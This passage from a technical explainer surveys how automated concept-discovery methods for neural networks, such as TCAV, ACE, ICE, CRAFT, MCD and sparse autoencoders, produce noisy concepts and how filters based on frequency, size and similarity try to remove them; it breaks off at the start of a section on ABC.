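# Filtering noisy concepts from automated concept-based explanations of neural networks

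## What concept-based explanations are and what makes a concept noisy

A concept-based explanation describes what a neural network's predictions depend on in terms of properties people recognise, such as a texture, a shape or part of an object. For example, it might attribute the label "police van" to wheels and a police logo. In older methods, a person names each concept and supplies examples of it. Newer methods automatically search a trained network for candidate concepts. Many candidates are useless because they are jumbles of unrelated image patches, duplicates of other candidates, or patterns that don't affect the network's output. A person can sort a few dozen candidates by hand, but some methods return more than a hundred thousand, so researchers have looked for rules to filter them.

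### Activations and directions

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones. The list of numbers a layer produces for one input, or for part of an input, is called an activation.

A simplified layer might produce only three numbers, whereas real layers produce hundreds or thousands. Suppose a photo patch containing a wheel gives (4, 1, 0), a wheel from another photo gives (7, 2, 1), and a patch of grass gives (0, 1, 5). Each list is also an arrow in three-dimensional space, and the two wheel arrows point almost the same way. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows align in direction. It is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. It ranges from -1 for opposite directions, through 0 for right angles, to 1 for the same direction. The similarity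 is 0.99 between the two wheels and 0.05 between the first wheel and the grass. Because cosine similarity ignores the arrows' lengths, a faint wheel and a vivid one can still match.

Most methods in this field represent a concept as a direction in the network's activation space, called a concept vector. They assume that a single direction corresponds to a single recognisable thing.

### Explaining by pixels and explaining by concepts

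Earlier explanation methods mostly scored the raw parts of the input. A saliency map, for instance, weights each pixel of a picture by how strongly the class score responds to a small change in that pixel. Each map covers only one picture, so learning about the whole class means looking through many maps and generalising by eye.

People are bad at telling from a saliency map what a network relied on. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained networks on photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed on each photo, and varied how often the word matched the picture. They then tested the networks on photos without captions. If a network stayed accurate, it had been relying on the picture, so the test gave an approximate right answer to check explanations against. Fifty people looked at saliency maps for two of these networks and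 rated how much the picture and the caption mattered. Their ratings matched the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

This test was small, with three classes and two kinds of saliency map, but it shows that a map of bright pixels doesn't give a single number for "caption" and another for "cab". Kim and colleagues computed such numbers for the same networks, and the numbers closely followed the approximate right answer.

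### Testing a concept that a person supplies

Their method is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which they presented at a machine learning conference in 2018. To find out whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" score, an analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Collect photos of striped things, and a second set of random photos. Small sets can be enough: Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept to find that "arms" mattered to the class "dumbbell".
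2. Run both sets through the network as far as one chosen layer, and record the activations.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. A linear classifier draws a flat boundary, which in three dimensions is a plane. The concept vector is the normal to that boundary, the arrow at right angles to it, pointing to the striped side.
4. Take photos of zebras, nudge the activation of each a tiny distance along the concept vector, and record whether the zebra score goes up.

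The rate of change in step 4 is a directional derivative. Write $f(x)$ for the activation of image $x$ at the chosen layer, $h_k$ for the rest of the network, which turns that activation into a score for class $k$, and $v_C$ for the vector of concept $C$, scaled to length 1. The sensitivity of the class score to the concept at image $x$ is then

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(f(x) + \epsilon v_C) - h_k(f(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v_C$$

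and the TCAV score is the share of the class's images $X_k$ for which this number is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

In the three-number layer above, a classifier that separates wheels from grass might return the vector (0.8, 0, -0.6). If the gradient of the "police van" score at some image is (0.5, 0.2, -0.3), the sensitivity is 0.40 + 0.18 = 0.58, which is positive, so the image counts. If 45 of 50 police van images count, the score is 0.9. Only the sign of each sensitivity matters, not its size, so a concept that raises the class score slightly in every image gets a 1, the same as a concept that dominates the prediction.

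Many of the results matched common sense, such as the relevance of red to fire engines and stripes to zebras. Others exposed a bias, such as the high relevance of the concept "female" to the class "apron".

A weakness of the recipe is that it always returns a vector. If random photos replace the striped ones, step 3 still produces a boundary with a normal, which is why Kim and colleagues added a significance test over repeated runs. Later work found problems even with sensible examples. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes earlier studies in which the vector for one concept changed with the layer, the set of examples and the concept's position in the image. *ICON decomposition* (2026) adds that a concept's score includes the contribution of correlated concepts, so a score for "wheel" may partly be a score for "road".

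### Why researchers turned to automatic discovery

TCAV tests only the concepts that someone chooses. Each new concept needs its own labelled examples, and Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, single out this labour as a problem with the original approach. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, put more weight on human bias, arguing that the space of possible concepts is unlimited and people may pick the wrong ones. TCAV scores don't show when this has happened. Several concepts may be mildly related to a prediction while the one that drives it remains undiscovered, as Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) point out in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*.

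Ghorbani and colleagues built ACE, an automatic method that cuts the images of a class into segments and clusters similar segments into concepts. For the class "basketball", ACE ranked the players' jerseys as the most important concept, ahead of the ball. The researchers checked 50 training images and found a jersey in 48. An analyst choosing concepts by hand would probably have started with the ball and might never have considered the jerseys.

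In the user study of *ESCAPE* (2023), an interactive tool for finding a model's systematic errors, participants looked for concepts by hand with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.39. Most of the concepts they picked were right, but they missed more than half of those present and had particular difficulty with rare ones. The paper also cites automatic methods that miss over 60% of the coherent groups in the data and are less precise about the ones they find. Automatic discovery removes the need to guess concepts in advance, but it produces a list with more noisy concepts.

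What counts as rubbish depends on what a concept is supposed to be. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, define a concept as any function that assigns each input a number between 0 and 1. This is convenient for proving theorems, but it admits "has an even number of blue pixels" on the same terms as "contains a wheel". Ghorbani and colleagues thought a precise definition hard to give and set out three requirements instead:

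- Meaningfulness: an example of the concept means something on its own, and different people attach similar meanings to it. A single pixel fails this, while a patch of fur may pass.
- Coherence: the examples look like each other and unlike the examples of other concepts.
- Importance: the network needs the concept to be present in order to predict the class correctly.

They offered these as a starting point. The importance requirement is also stricter than the test they used for it. ACE ranks concepts by TCAV score, which measures whether a small shift towards the concept would raise the class score. Such a shift can raise the score even when the network would classify well without the concept.

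### Five faults

The three requirements apply to one concept at a time. A long list can go wrong in further ways, because two good concepts may be the same one, and a concept may vanish when somebody runs the method again. A noisy concept, in the sense used from here on, is a candidate with at least one of these faults:

1. It is incoherent: its examples do not resemble each other. ACE occasionally returned clusters of segments with no visible common theme. Ghorbani and colleagues suspected errors in the segmentation or the clustering, but also allowed that things similar to the network may not be similar to people.
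2. It is redundant: another candidate already stands for the same thing. ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three separate concepts.
3. It is rare in the data. Many segments of the same grass, all from one photo, will form a tidy cluster that has little to do with the class as a whole.
4. It has no effect on the model. Asphalt appears in almost every photo of a police van, yet ACE found it unimportant for predicting one.
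5. It is not reproducible. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Two SAEs with 131,000 entries each, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B with different random starting weights, had only 30% of their entries, or features, in common.

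None of these faults implies another. The asphalt cluster is coherent and common, and fails only on its effect. The three ocean surfaces are each coherent and all have high TCAV scores, so any duplication is apparent only when someone compares them. They may not be duplicates, since Ghorbani and colleagues could not tell whether the network represents the three differently. Paulo and Belrose found an SAE feature for definite articles and other words common in legal and formal language. Its written description scored 0.91 out of 1 for identifying the texts where the feature was active. In a second run, the feature's counterpart was a poorly described feature for punctuation and short connecting words. The similarity between the two features was 0.27, far below the 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose required for a match.

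The faults tend to occur together. The incoherent clusters in ACE never ranked among the five most important concepts in any of the 100 classes that Ghorbani and colleagues examined. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) found that the SAE features that reappear across runs carry most of the signal relevant to the model's predictions. But according to the paper, the unstable features shouldn't be dismissed as failures. Each has little effect individually, but together they reflect a structure that recurs across runs and is divided differently in each one.

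A network can depend on things people have no word for, so being hard to name does not by itself make a concept noisy. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) examined features of the language model Gemma 2 2B that activated on words forming no readable pattern. When they removed some of these directions from the activations, the model's certainty about the next word shifted much more than when they removed randomly chosen ones. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted chess concepts from the program AlphaZero that lay outside the usual human vocabulary of the game, and four grandmasters were able to learn from them. Other concepts may be impossible to translate into human terms. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls these "alien concepts" and treats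 the claim that few of them are vital to how networks behave as a conjecture on which the whole field rests.

### Filters and their two errors

A filter is a rule that keeps or drops candidate concepts without a person looking at each one. It can err by keeping a noisy concept or dropping a real one.

The rule "keep every feature that a language model can describe well" can keep noise. The usual measure is the auto-interpretation score, which records how well a language model can predict where a feature is active from a written description of it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with randomly set weights. In many settings, the scores were similar to those from trained models, so the rule would keep many of these features. Some may well track something real in the text,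 such as a particular word, but none can reflect anything the model has learned, because it was never trained.

Sun and colleagues describe a case of the opposite error, in which a filter would drop meaningful features. An SAE feature should be active on few words, so features active on more than a tenth of them look like by-products of training. The researchers removed the directions of these features from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. Very few frequently active features came back, but many more appeared when the researchers instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features. The frequent activity therefore originates in the language model. Several of the features had identifiable functions, such as tracking the position in a sentence or promoting words that begin with a certain letter.

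A stricter threshold removes more noise but also discards more real concepts. Discarding a real concept is the worse error because readers never see what was dropped, whereas they may notice that a noisy concept left on the list makes no sense. Rare concepts are the most likely to be discarded, and people searching by hand also tend to miss them. For example, a rule that removes grass found in a single photo would also remove a watermark that appears in three photos and decides the prediction in all of them.

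## How candidate concepts are extracted and where noise enters

Automatic discovery starts from a table of one layer's activations. Each row holds the activation for one image, one piece of an image or one word, and each column holds one of the numbers the layer produces. A discovery method then finds a set of vectors that summarises the table. ACE clusters the rows, the later methods ICE and CRAFT factorize the table, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) train a second network to reconstruct it. All of these methods need settings that the data doesn't determine, such as how to cut up an image or how many concepts to return, and much of the noise comes from these settings.

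### Clustering image segments

ACE explains one class at a time. Ghorbani and colleagues took 50 training images of a class and segmented them with SLIC, a fast algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. They segmented each image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts of objects and textures. This gives 145 segments per image and 7,250 per class.

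SLIC uses only the pixels, so the segments are the same whichever network is under study. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, object that such segments need not be meaningful to the model. If a network recognises a van by the way its wheels meet the body, a segment boundary there splits the concept before the search begins. Poor segments also lead to incoherent clusters. Ghorbani and colleagues knew that SLIC would return some segments that are meaningless and others that cover several things, but accepted this because most networks that segment by meaning are slow and can't work at several resolutions.

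ACE next feeds each segment to the network. The network accepts only images of a fixed size, so ACE first fills the area around the segment with grey and stretches the result to that size. Inception-V3 treats this grey as zero, but a network may still react to it. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* cites evidence that many fill colours can bias a prediction. Two thin segments could therefore end up in the same cluster because both are surrounded by a lot of grey.

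Stretching also removes information about size. Ghorbani and colleagues present this as a success because two car windows, one twice as big as the other, ended up in the same concept. Vielhaben and colleagues consider it a drawback, along with the distorted proportions. Which view is right depends on whether the network uses size, and we can't tell that from the clusters.

ACE then records each segment's activation at one layer of Inception-V3. Earlier layers are better at matching colours and textures, and later ones at matching objects. Ghorbani and colleagues chose the "mixed_8" layer as the best compromise and used it for every concept.

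Finally, K-means clustering sorts the activations $a_i$ into $K = 25$ groups. It looks for 25 centres $\mu_k$ that minimise the total squared distance from each activation to its nearest centre:

$$\min_{\mu_1, \dots, \mu_{25}} \sum_i \min_k \lVert a_i - \mu_k \rVert^2$$

K-means alternates between assigning every activation to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its cluster. It returns 25 clusters however many concepts the class contains. Too few centres can put unrelated segments in the same cluster, while too many can split one concept across several. Ghorbani and colleagues tried a method that sets the number of clusters automatically, but it typically produced 30 to 70, which they then had to merge. K-means with 25 clusters gave the best results. They suggest tuning ACE's settings for each class, since natural scenes may contain fewer concepts than city scenes.

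Plain distance causes a further problem because it depends on the length of an activation as well as its direction. In the three-number layer from the previous section, a faint wheel might give (4, 1, 0), a vivid wheel (12, 3, 0) and grass (0, 1, 5). The two wheels point in the same direction, but the faint wheel is 8.2 from the vivid one and only 6.4 from the grass, so K-means may put the wheels in different groups. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, describe this as one way clustering produces near-identical concepts. They add that a few isolated activations can attract a cluster centre and produce a meaningless concept.

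K-means also puts each segment in exactly one group, so a segment showing a wheel and some road counts as an example of a wheel or of road, but not both. After clustering, ACE removes some of this noise by discarding outlying segments, as well as clusters whose segments come from only a few images.

### Factorizing the activations

Zhang and colleagues' method, ICE, replaces the segments and the clustering with a matrix factorization. Most layers of a convolutional network preserve the layout of the image, so each of them outputs a grid with a list of numbers at each position. In the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the grid is 7 by 7 for an input of standard size. ICE puts the lists from all positions in all images of a class into one table, which it then factorizes. The network processes only whole images, so ICE needs no padding.

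Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) then approximates this table $A$ by the product of two smaller tables:

$$\min_{W \ge 0,\; H \ge 0} \lVert A - WH^\top \rVert^2$$

Each column of $H$ is a concept vector. Each row of $W$ gives the amounts of the concepts in the corresponding row of $A$, and the double bars stand for the sum of all squared errors. For example, two wheel patches might have the activations (4, 1, 0) and (7, 2, 1), and a grass patch (0, 1, 5). With the concept vectors (4, 1, 0) for "wheel" and (0, 1, 5) for "grass", the second wheel patch is roughly 1.75 parts wheel and 0.2 parts grass, which gives (7, 1.95, 1). A patch can thus contain several concepts in different amounts, which K-means does not allow.

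NMF's requirement that no entry be negative suits networks whose activations are never below zero, and it means concepts can't cancel each other out. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard factorization without this requirement, reconstructs the activations more accurately. However, some of its directions point to negative values, which have no obvious meaning here, and participants in a user study found its concepts harder to recognise than NMF's.

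The user still has to choose the number of concepts, and in NMF, changing that number changes every concept. If a single concept has to represent all three activations above, the best vector is proportional to (1, 0.30, 0.20), which is a wheel with some grass mixed in. With two concepts, the wheel vector becomes roughly (1, 0.25, 0), because the grass now has its own vector. Zhang and colleagues point out that PCA keeps its existing vectors when it adds another, whereas NMF adjusts them all. Filtering three concepts out of a list of 25 therefore doesn't leave the same 22 concepts that NMF would have found with the number set to 22.

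More concepts make the approximation more accurate. Zhang and colleagues fed the rebuilt activations to the rest of the network for all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, and for 200 bird species. With 30 or more concepts per class, NMF and PCA lost 2 to 5% of the classification accuracy. K-means did worst because it replaces each activation with the centre of its group, which discards the most information.

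Even when NMF rebuilds the activations accurately, some of its concepts may not matter to the network. The NMF objective contains no class score, so a common background that fills many grid positions gets a concept vector whether or not the network uses it. NMF can also miss a rare concept that the network does use. If the decisive watermark from the previous section fills one position in each of its three photos, it affects only three of the 2,450 rows that fifty images give, so ignoring it barely increases the total error.

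### Random crops and sub-concepts

Fel, Picard and colleagues criticize ICE in *CRAFT* because it can split grass at the bottom of a picture and grass at the top into two concepts, which they attribute to its use of single grid positions. ICE puts all positions into the same table, so this can happen only when the network's activations for the two patches differ. The duplication may therefore reflect something the network encodes, but it is still a problem for a reader who wants one concept for grass.

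CRAFT applies NMF to square crops taken at random from the images. It enlarges each crop to the network's input size and averages the activation over all grid positions, so each crop contributes one row to the table. Modern networks are often trained on crops, so these inputs are closer to their training data than segments on grey are. Fel and colleagues choose the images by the network's prediction rather than the true label, so a photo of an astronaut that the network classifies as "shovel" is included in the analysis of "shovel".

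Random crops are not aligned with object boundaries, so many contain both a wheel and the road beneath it. NMF can separate the two only if their proportions vary from crop to crop. If the ratio is always the same, a single "wheel on road" vector fits the data as well as two separate vectors.

The choice of layer matters too. Towards the output of a classifier, the activations of a class's images become more and more alike, and different concepts merge. CRAFT addresses this by recursion:

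1. Factorize the activations at a late layer.
2. Pick a concept that is hard to understand, and select the 10% of crops with the largest amounts of it.
3. Feed those crops through the network again, record their activations at an earlier layer, and factorize those.

The resulting vectors are sub-concepts of the original concept. In a user study, participants mostly found that a crop fitted its sub-concept better than the parent concept. But someone has to decide which concepts are hard to understand. NMF also returns as many sub-concepts as the user requests, whether or not the parent has distinct parts, so applying recursion to every concept would add redundant candidates.

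NMF has another weakness, which is that its solution is generally not unique. For some invertible matrices $Q$, the tables $WQ$ and $HQ^{-\top}$ also have no negative entries, and then

$$(WQ)(HQ^{-\top})^\top = WQQ^{-1}H^\top = WH^\top$$

The error is identical, but the concept vectors differ. Finding the best factorization is also computationally intractable in general. In practice, an algorithm improves $W$ and $H$ in turn until it reaches a solution that no small change can improve, and that solution may depend on the starting values. Fel and colleagues observed little variation between runs, but they warn that this isn't guaranteed.

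### Concepts with more than one direction

All the methods described so far represent a concept by a single vector. Vielhaben and colleagues argue that this splits some concepts into many pieces, so their method, MCD, lets a concept span several directions. A concept with two directions, for example, is a plane through the origin of the activation space, and every activation in that plane counts as an instance of it.

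MCD finds these planes, or their equivalents in more dimensions, with a technique called sparse subspace clustering. It writes each activation as a weighted sum of as few other activations as possible. Activations from the same plane can be built from one another, so they tend to appear in each other's sums, and a standard algorithm then groups those that do. The vivid wheel (12, 3, 0) is three times the faint wheel (4, 1, 0), so this method is likely to group them, even though K-means might separate them. PCA then finds the main directions of each group, and a rule of thumb sets how many there are.

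Like ICE, MCD uses the activations at all grid positions of whole images, so it has no segments and no padding. It also offers a way to choose the number of concepts. In a network whose last step is linear, the score for a class is a weighted sum of the final activations, with a weight vector $w$. MCD splits $w$ into a part that the concepts can express and a remainder $w^\perp$ at right angles to all of them. The completeness score is

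$$\eta = 1 - \frac{\lVert w^\perp \rVert^2}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

Suppose the weights for "police van" are (0.5, 0.2, -0.3) and the concepts together cover the first two dimensions. Then $w^\perp$ is (0, 0, -0.3), and the score is 1 - 0.09/0.38 = 0.76. In their main comparisons, Vielhaben and colleagues added concepts until the score reached 0.5.

This makes the number of concepts depend on the model, unlike a fixed list length of 10 or 25. But the score measures only how much of $w$ the concepts cover together, and enough arbitrary directions would cover all of it. Vielhaben and colleagues report that MCD needs far fewer concepts than single-direction methods to reach a given score. This is partly because each MCD concept can span several directions, so ten concepts with five directions each can cover fifty dimensions.

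For a photo of a police van, they interpret MCD's concepts as windows or livery, livery, blue lights, building, and tyres. Livery appears twice, which suggests redundancy. Grobrügge and colleagues found more generally that MCD's concepts for a class were so similar that people who recognised them individually had trouble telling them apart. They also criticise the ambiguous, block-like regions that appear when MCD enlarges its coarse grid to the size of the photo. MCD's concepts can also be incoherent, because MCD measures a concept's strength by the length of the activation's component within the plane, so two activations pointing in quite different directions can be equally strong examples.

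### Better segments without padding

Grobrügge and colleagues combined MCD with segments from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network trained on human-annotated masks to outline objects. Their method, HU-MCD, applies SAM to 400 images per class, keeps the finest available segmentation of each image, and ignores masks that cover less than 1% of the image.

HU-MCD sends the image and the mask through the network together instead of placing each segment on grey. At each layer, it removes activations that depend only on the hidden area and fills the border of the visible area with averages of neighbouring values. HU-MCD modifies this scheme because SAM's outlines are so tight that filling from the first layer could erase the shape of a well-cut tyre. It applies the masking only after the first layer, which lets in a narrow strip of the surroundings. For masks that cover more than a quarter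 of the image, it trims the edge so that a mask of the background doesn't reveal the outline of the object in front of it.

HU-MCD then groups the segments by sparse subspace clustering and sets the number of clusters to the average number of segments per image. This number adapts to the class but is still a guess, and it would be too low for a class whose images each contain a few different things. In a user study, participants recognised 67% of HU-MCD's concepts, compared with 50% for MCD and 46% for ACE. One of the concepts it found for "tailed frog" was human hands, probably because the network learned from the way people photograph frogs.

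The original objection to ACE still applies to SAM's cleaner outlines, because SAM's segments, like SLIC's, don't depend on the network under study. SAM's segments also follow what human annotators considered an object, so a method that starts from them will favour concepts that people recognise. A high recognition rate is therefore weaker evidence that the network uses the same units.

### Sparse autoencoders

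The methods above typically return 10 to 25 concepts for a class. A sparse autoencoder learns thousands at once from activations of all kinds. For each activation $x$, an encoder computes a code $z$, which lists how strongly each feature is active, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from the code:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ex + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of $D$ are the features' directions, each scaled to length 1. Training adjusts $E$, $b$ and $D$ to minimise the average of

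$$\lVert x - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

over a large set of activations. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The second penalises the total activity in the code, which pushes most entries to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries of each code.

The dictionary $D$ usually has several times more features than the activation has dimensions, so their directions overlap. In three dimensions, only three arrows can be at right angles to one another, so a fourth must lean towards at least one of them. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that interference between two features depends on more than the angle between them. They multiply the cosine similarity of the two directions by how often both features are active together and by the average product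 of their strengths when they are. If that average product is 4, two features with a similarity of 0.5 that are both active in 1% of inputs score 0.02, while two with a similarity of 0.1 that are both active in half of all inputs score 0.2.

Treating every pair of similar directions as duplicates would be too crude. But a concept can also split into features that point in similar directions and are never active together, so low interference doesn't prove that two features are distinct.

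Some features never activate. When ReLU sets a feature to zero for every training input, the main loss provides no gradient to change it, so it tends to stay at zero. These dead features are the easiest noise to remove, and developers often add a loss term to revive them. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) used one such term and kept inactive features below 0.4% in its main experiments, or about a dozen out of 3,072. Features that activate on only a few inputs are harder to judge because they may be either rare concepts or by-products of training.

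### Splitting and absorption

The sparsity penalty can also distort features that look good. Suppose a language model represents "begins with s" by a direction $g$ and the word "snake" by a direction $t$, both of length 1 and at right angles, so the activation for "snake" is $g + t$. An SAE with one feature for each direction needs both at strength 1, for a total activity of 2. An SAE with a combined feature in the direction $(g + t)/\sqrt{2}$ needs only that feature, at strength $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the combined feature has a lower penalty. In a TopK SAE, it would take up one of the $k$ active feature slots instead of two.

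The SAE may therefore learn the combined feature, and the general feature for "begins with s" then doesn't activate on "snake", though it still activates on "soap" and "seven". This is called feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. The general feature's strongest examples still look coherent, so people can notice the gap only by checking words that should activate the feature but don't.

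In feature splitting, the general feature disappears. If the dictionary has room for a combined feature for every common word that begins with s, the SAE no longer needs one for the letter. A small dictionary may contain one feature for dogs, while a larger one has separate features for poodles and terriers. Dictionary size thus has a similar effect to the number of clusters in ACE. The breeds may be useful concepts, but someone who asks whether the network relies on "dog" has to combine their features again. According to Costa and Tolooshams, Dorrell (2026) showed that both effects follow from the conditions that an optimal solution to this kind of loss must satisfy.

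### How independent patches fragment visual concepts

In images, SAEs often break up a concept within a single photo. For example, one feature covers part of a staircase, another covers the rest, and both have holes. A vision transformer, a common type of image network, divides a photo into a grid of patches and computes an activation for each. Mencattini and colleagues attribute the broken-up features partly to the SAE's loss, which treats the codes of different patches as independent. The loss is a sum over the patches, with no term that links neighbours. Shuffling the patches would leave it unchanged, so it is no lower for a feature that covers a connected region than for one that covers scattered pieces.

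Real activations don't behave this way. In DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, the activations of neighbouring patches predicted a patch's activation better than those of an equal number of random patches from the same photo.

The researchers then built an SAE that takes neighbours into account, called Spatial-SAE. It divides the code of each patch into a smooth part, estimated from the surrounding patches, and a local part for details such as edges. If $s_i$ is the smooth part at patch $i$, the loss contains the extra term

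$$\frac{\mu}{2} \sum_{(i,j)} \lVert s_i - s_j \rVert^2$$

where the sum runs over all pairs of nearby patches and $\mu$ sets the strength. The term makes it costly to explain neighbouring patches with different features. A matching term encourages the local parts of neighbours to differ.

They compared it with ordinary SAEs on ADE20K, a collection of photos in which people have labelled every pixel as wall, sky, person and so on. Each photo was represented by 256 patches with 768 activations each, and both kinds of SAE had 3,072 features. For each labelled class, they found the feature whose active patches best matched the class's region, as measured by F1, which is high only if the feature covers most of the region and little else. They divided this score by the F1 of a simple classifier trained on the labels, so 100% would mean a single feature did as well as the classifier. The table shows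 the averages for TopK SAEs over five training runs, and the explained variance, which is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs.

| Active features per patch | Ordinary SAE: explained variance | Ordinary SAE: concept match | Spatial-SAE: explained variance | Spatial-SAE: concept match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 61.1% | 58.0% | 45.1% | 67.0% |
| 16 | 70.4% | 57.5% | 52.4% | 65.4% |
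| 64 | 83.3% | 52.6% | 61.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 91.2% | 48.0% | 69.1% | 57.3% |

With the same number of active features, Spatial-SAE always matched the labelled classes better but rebuilt the activations worse. Its codes also followed the outlines of labelled regions more closely. With 16 active features, a score for this rose from 15.5 to 25.9. The other three types of SAE in the study showed the same pattern.

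Part of Spatial-SAE's gain in concept match arises because it reconstructs less accurately. At an explained variance of about 61%, it scores 61.0% against 58.0% for an ordinary SAE, and at about 70% it has no advantage. The ordinary SAE never scored above 58.0% at any setting, so using fewer features doesn't bring it to Spatial-SAE's level. Its concept match fell steadily as its explained variance rose, so judging an SAE by explained variance can be misleading.

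Mencattini and colleagues also ran 300 matched comparisons for each type of SAE on artificial data with known concepts. Spatial-SAE recovered the concepts better in all 300 comparisons for TopK and in about 85% for the standard ReLU type. These figures overstate the effect of the neighbour terms, because Spatial-SAE received the smooth and local parts of the data separately while the ordinary SAE received only their sum. In follow-up tests with TopK, an SAE given the separate inputs but no neighbour terms had a higher F1 than the ordinary SAE in 98% of configurations. Adding weak neighbour terms improved F1 further in 91% of configurations, and terms ten times stronger did so in 79%. The assumption of independence therefore contributes to fragmentation, though the size of its contribution is clearer from the photos than from the artificial data.

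Fragmentation splits a concept across redundant features, each with examples that show only part of it. A filter that keeps the best feature and removes its near-duplicates would discard the parts of the concept that only they show, so merging the features may work better.

| Method | Source of noise | Resulting fault |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | Segments that ignore the network | Incoherent, or without effect on the model |
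| ACE | Grey padding and stretching | Incoherent |
| ACE | Fixed number of clusters | Incoherent if too few, redundant if too many |
| ACE | Distance that depends on length as well as direction | Redundant |
| ICE, CRAFT | Objective that rewards only accurate rebuilding | Without effect on the model; rare concepts missed |
| ICE, CRAFT | Several equally good factorizations | Not reproducible |
| CRAFT | Crops that cut across objects | Incoherent |
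| CRAFT | Recursion into sub-concepts | Redundant |
| MCD | Coarse grid and similar subspaces | Redundant or incoherent |
| HU-MCD | Segments based on human outlines | Without effect on the model |
| SAE | Features that never or hardly ever activate | Rare in the data |
| SAE | Feature splitting | Redundant |
| SAE | Feature absorption | Coherent examples that hide gaps |
| SAE | Patches treated as independent | Redundant and incomplete |

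## Filtering by a concept's own examples

The filters that require the least computation use only a candidate concept's examples and its vector. They check how many inputs the candidate covers, how similar its examples are, and how close its vector is to those of other candidates. These checks can identify rare, incoherent and redundant concepts, but not concepts that have no effect on the model, because none of the checks uses the network's output.

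### ACE's rules on size and frequency

Ghorbani and colleagues clean up the 25 clusters from K-means in two steps. In each cluster, ACE keeps only the 40 segments closest to the centre. The reasoning is that a segment far from the centre is either meaningless or belongs to a concept too rare to form its own cluster. ACE then keeps a cluster if it meets at least one of three conditions:

- High frequency: its segments come from more than half of the class's images.
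- Medium frequency and size: its segments come from more than a quarter of the images, and it has more segments than there are images.
- Large size: it has more than twice as many segments as there are images.

With 50 images, a cluster needs segments from at least 26 images, or 51 segments from at least 13 images, or 101 segments from any number of images. The published description puts the trimming first, but a trimmed cluster has at most 40 segments and cannot reach 51 or 101, so the size conditions make sense only for untrimmed clusters.

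Here is how the rules would treat five invented clusters for "police van":

| Cluster | Segments before trimming | Images | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt | 400 | 48 | Kept for high frequency |
| Tyres | 70 | 20 | Kept for medium frequency and size |
| Blue lights | 45 | 20 | Dropped |
| Grass | 110 | 2 | Kept for large size |
| Watermark | 9 | 3 | Dropped |

The rules should remove clusters like the grass cluster, but the large-size condition sets no minimum number of images. With 145 segments per photo, two photos of meadows can easily supply 110 segments. The condition is also easy to meet because the 7,250 segments of a class average 290 per cluster, so an average cluster passes on size alone. The rules therefore mainly remove small clusters.

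None of the three conditions measures coherence. For that, ACE relies on trimming, which keeps at most 1,000 of the 7,250 segments, or 14%. The examples a reader sees may therefore look much more uniform than their full cluster. Trimming also can't make a cluster coherent if it has no common theme, since 40 segments will always be closest to the centre, whether or not they are alike. This may be why a few incoherent concepts remained in ACE's output.

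### Activation frequency in sparse autoencoders

For an SAE feature, the counterpart of cluster size is the share of inputs on which the feature is active. A filter can set a lower limit on this share to remove dead and nearly dead features, and an upper limit to remove features that are active on almost every input.

If the sample is too small, the lower limit will remove rare features along with dead ones. A feature active on one input in 10,000 has a 37% chance of never appearing in a random sample of 10,000 inputs, because $(1 - 1/10{,}000)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37$. With 50,000 inputs, the chance falls to 0.7%.

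The right upper limit on how often a feature may be active depends on the type of SAE. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained three types on image patches. On an average patch, about half the features were active in the standard ReLU type, 20% in the TopK type, and 0.8% in a type based on matching pursuit, which adds features one at a time. These averages imply that a filter dropping every feature active on more than 10% of patches would remove at least 44% of the ReLU features and at most 8% of the matching pursuit features. Even a well-chosen limit removes some real concepts, such as the frequently active features in Gemma 2 2B that track the position in a sentence.

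### How ABC filters by similarity

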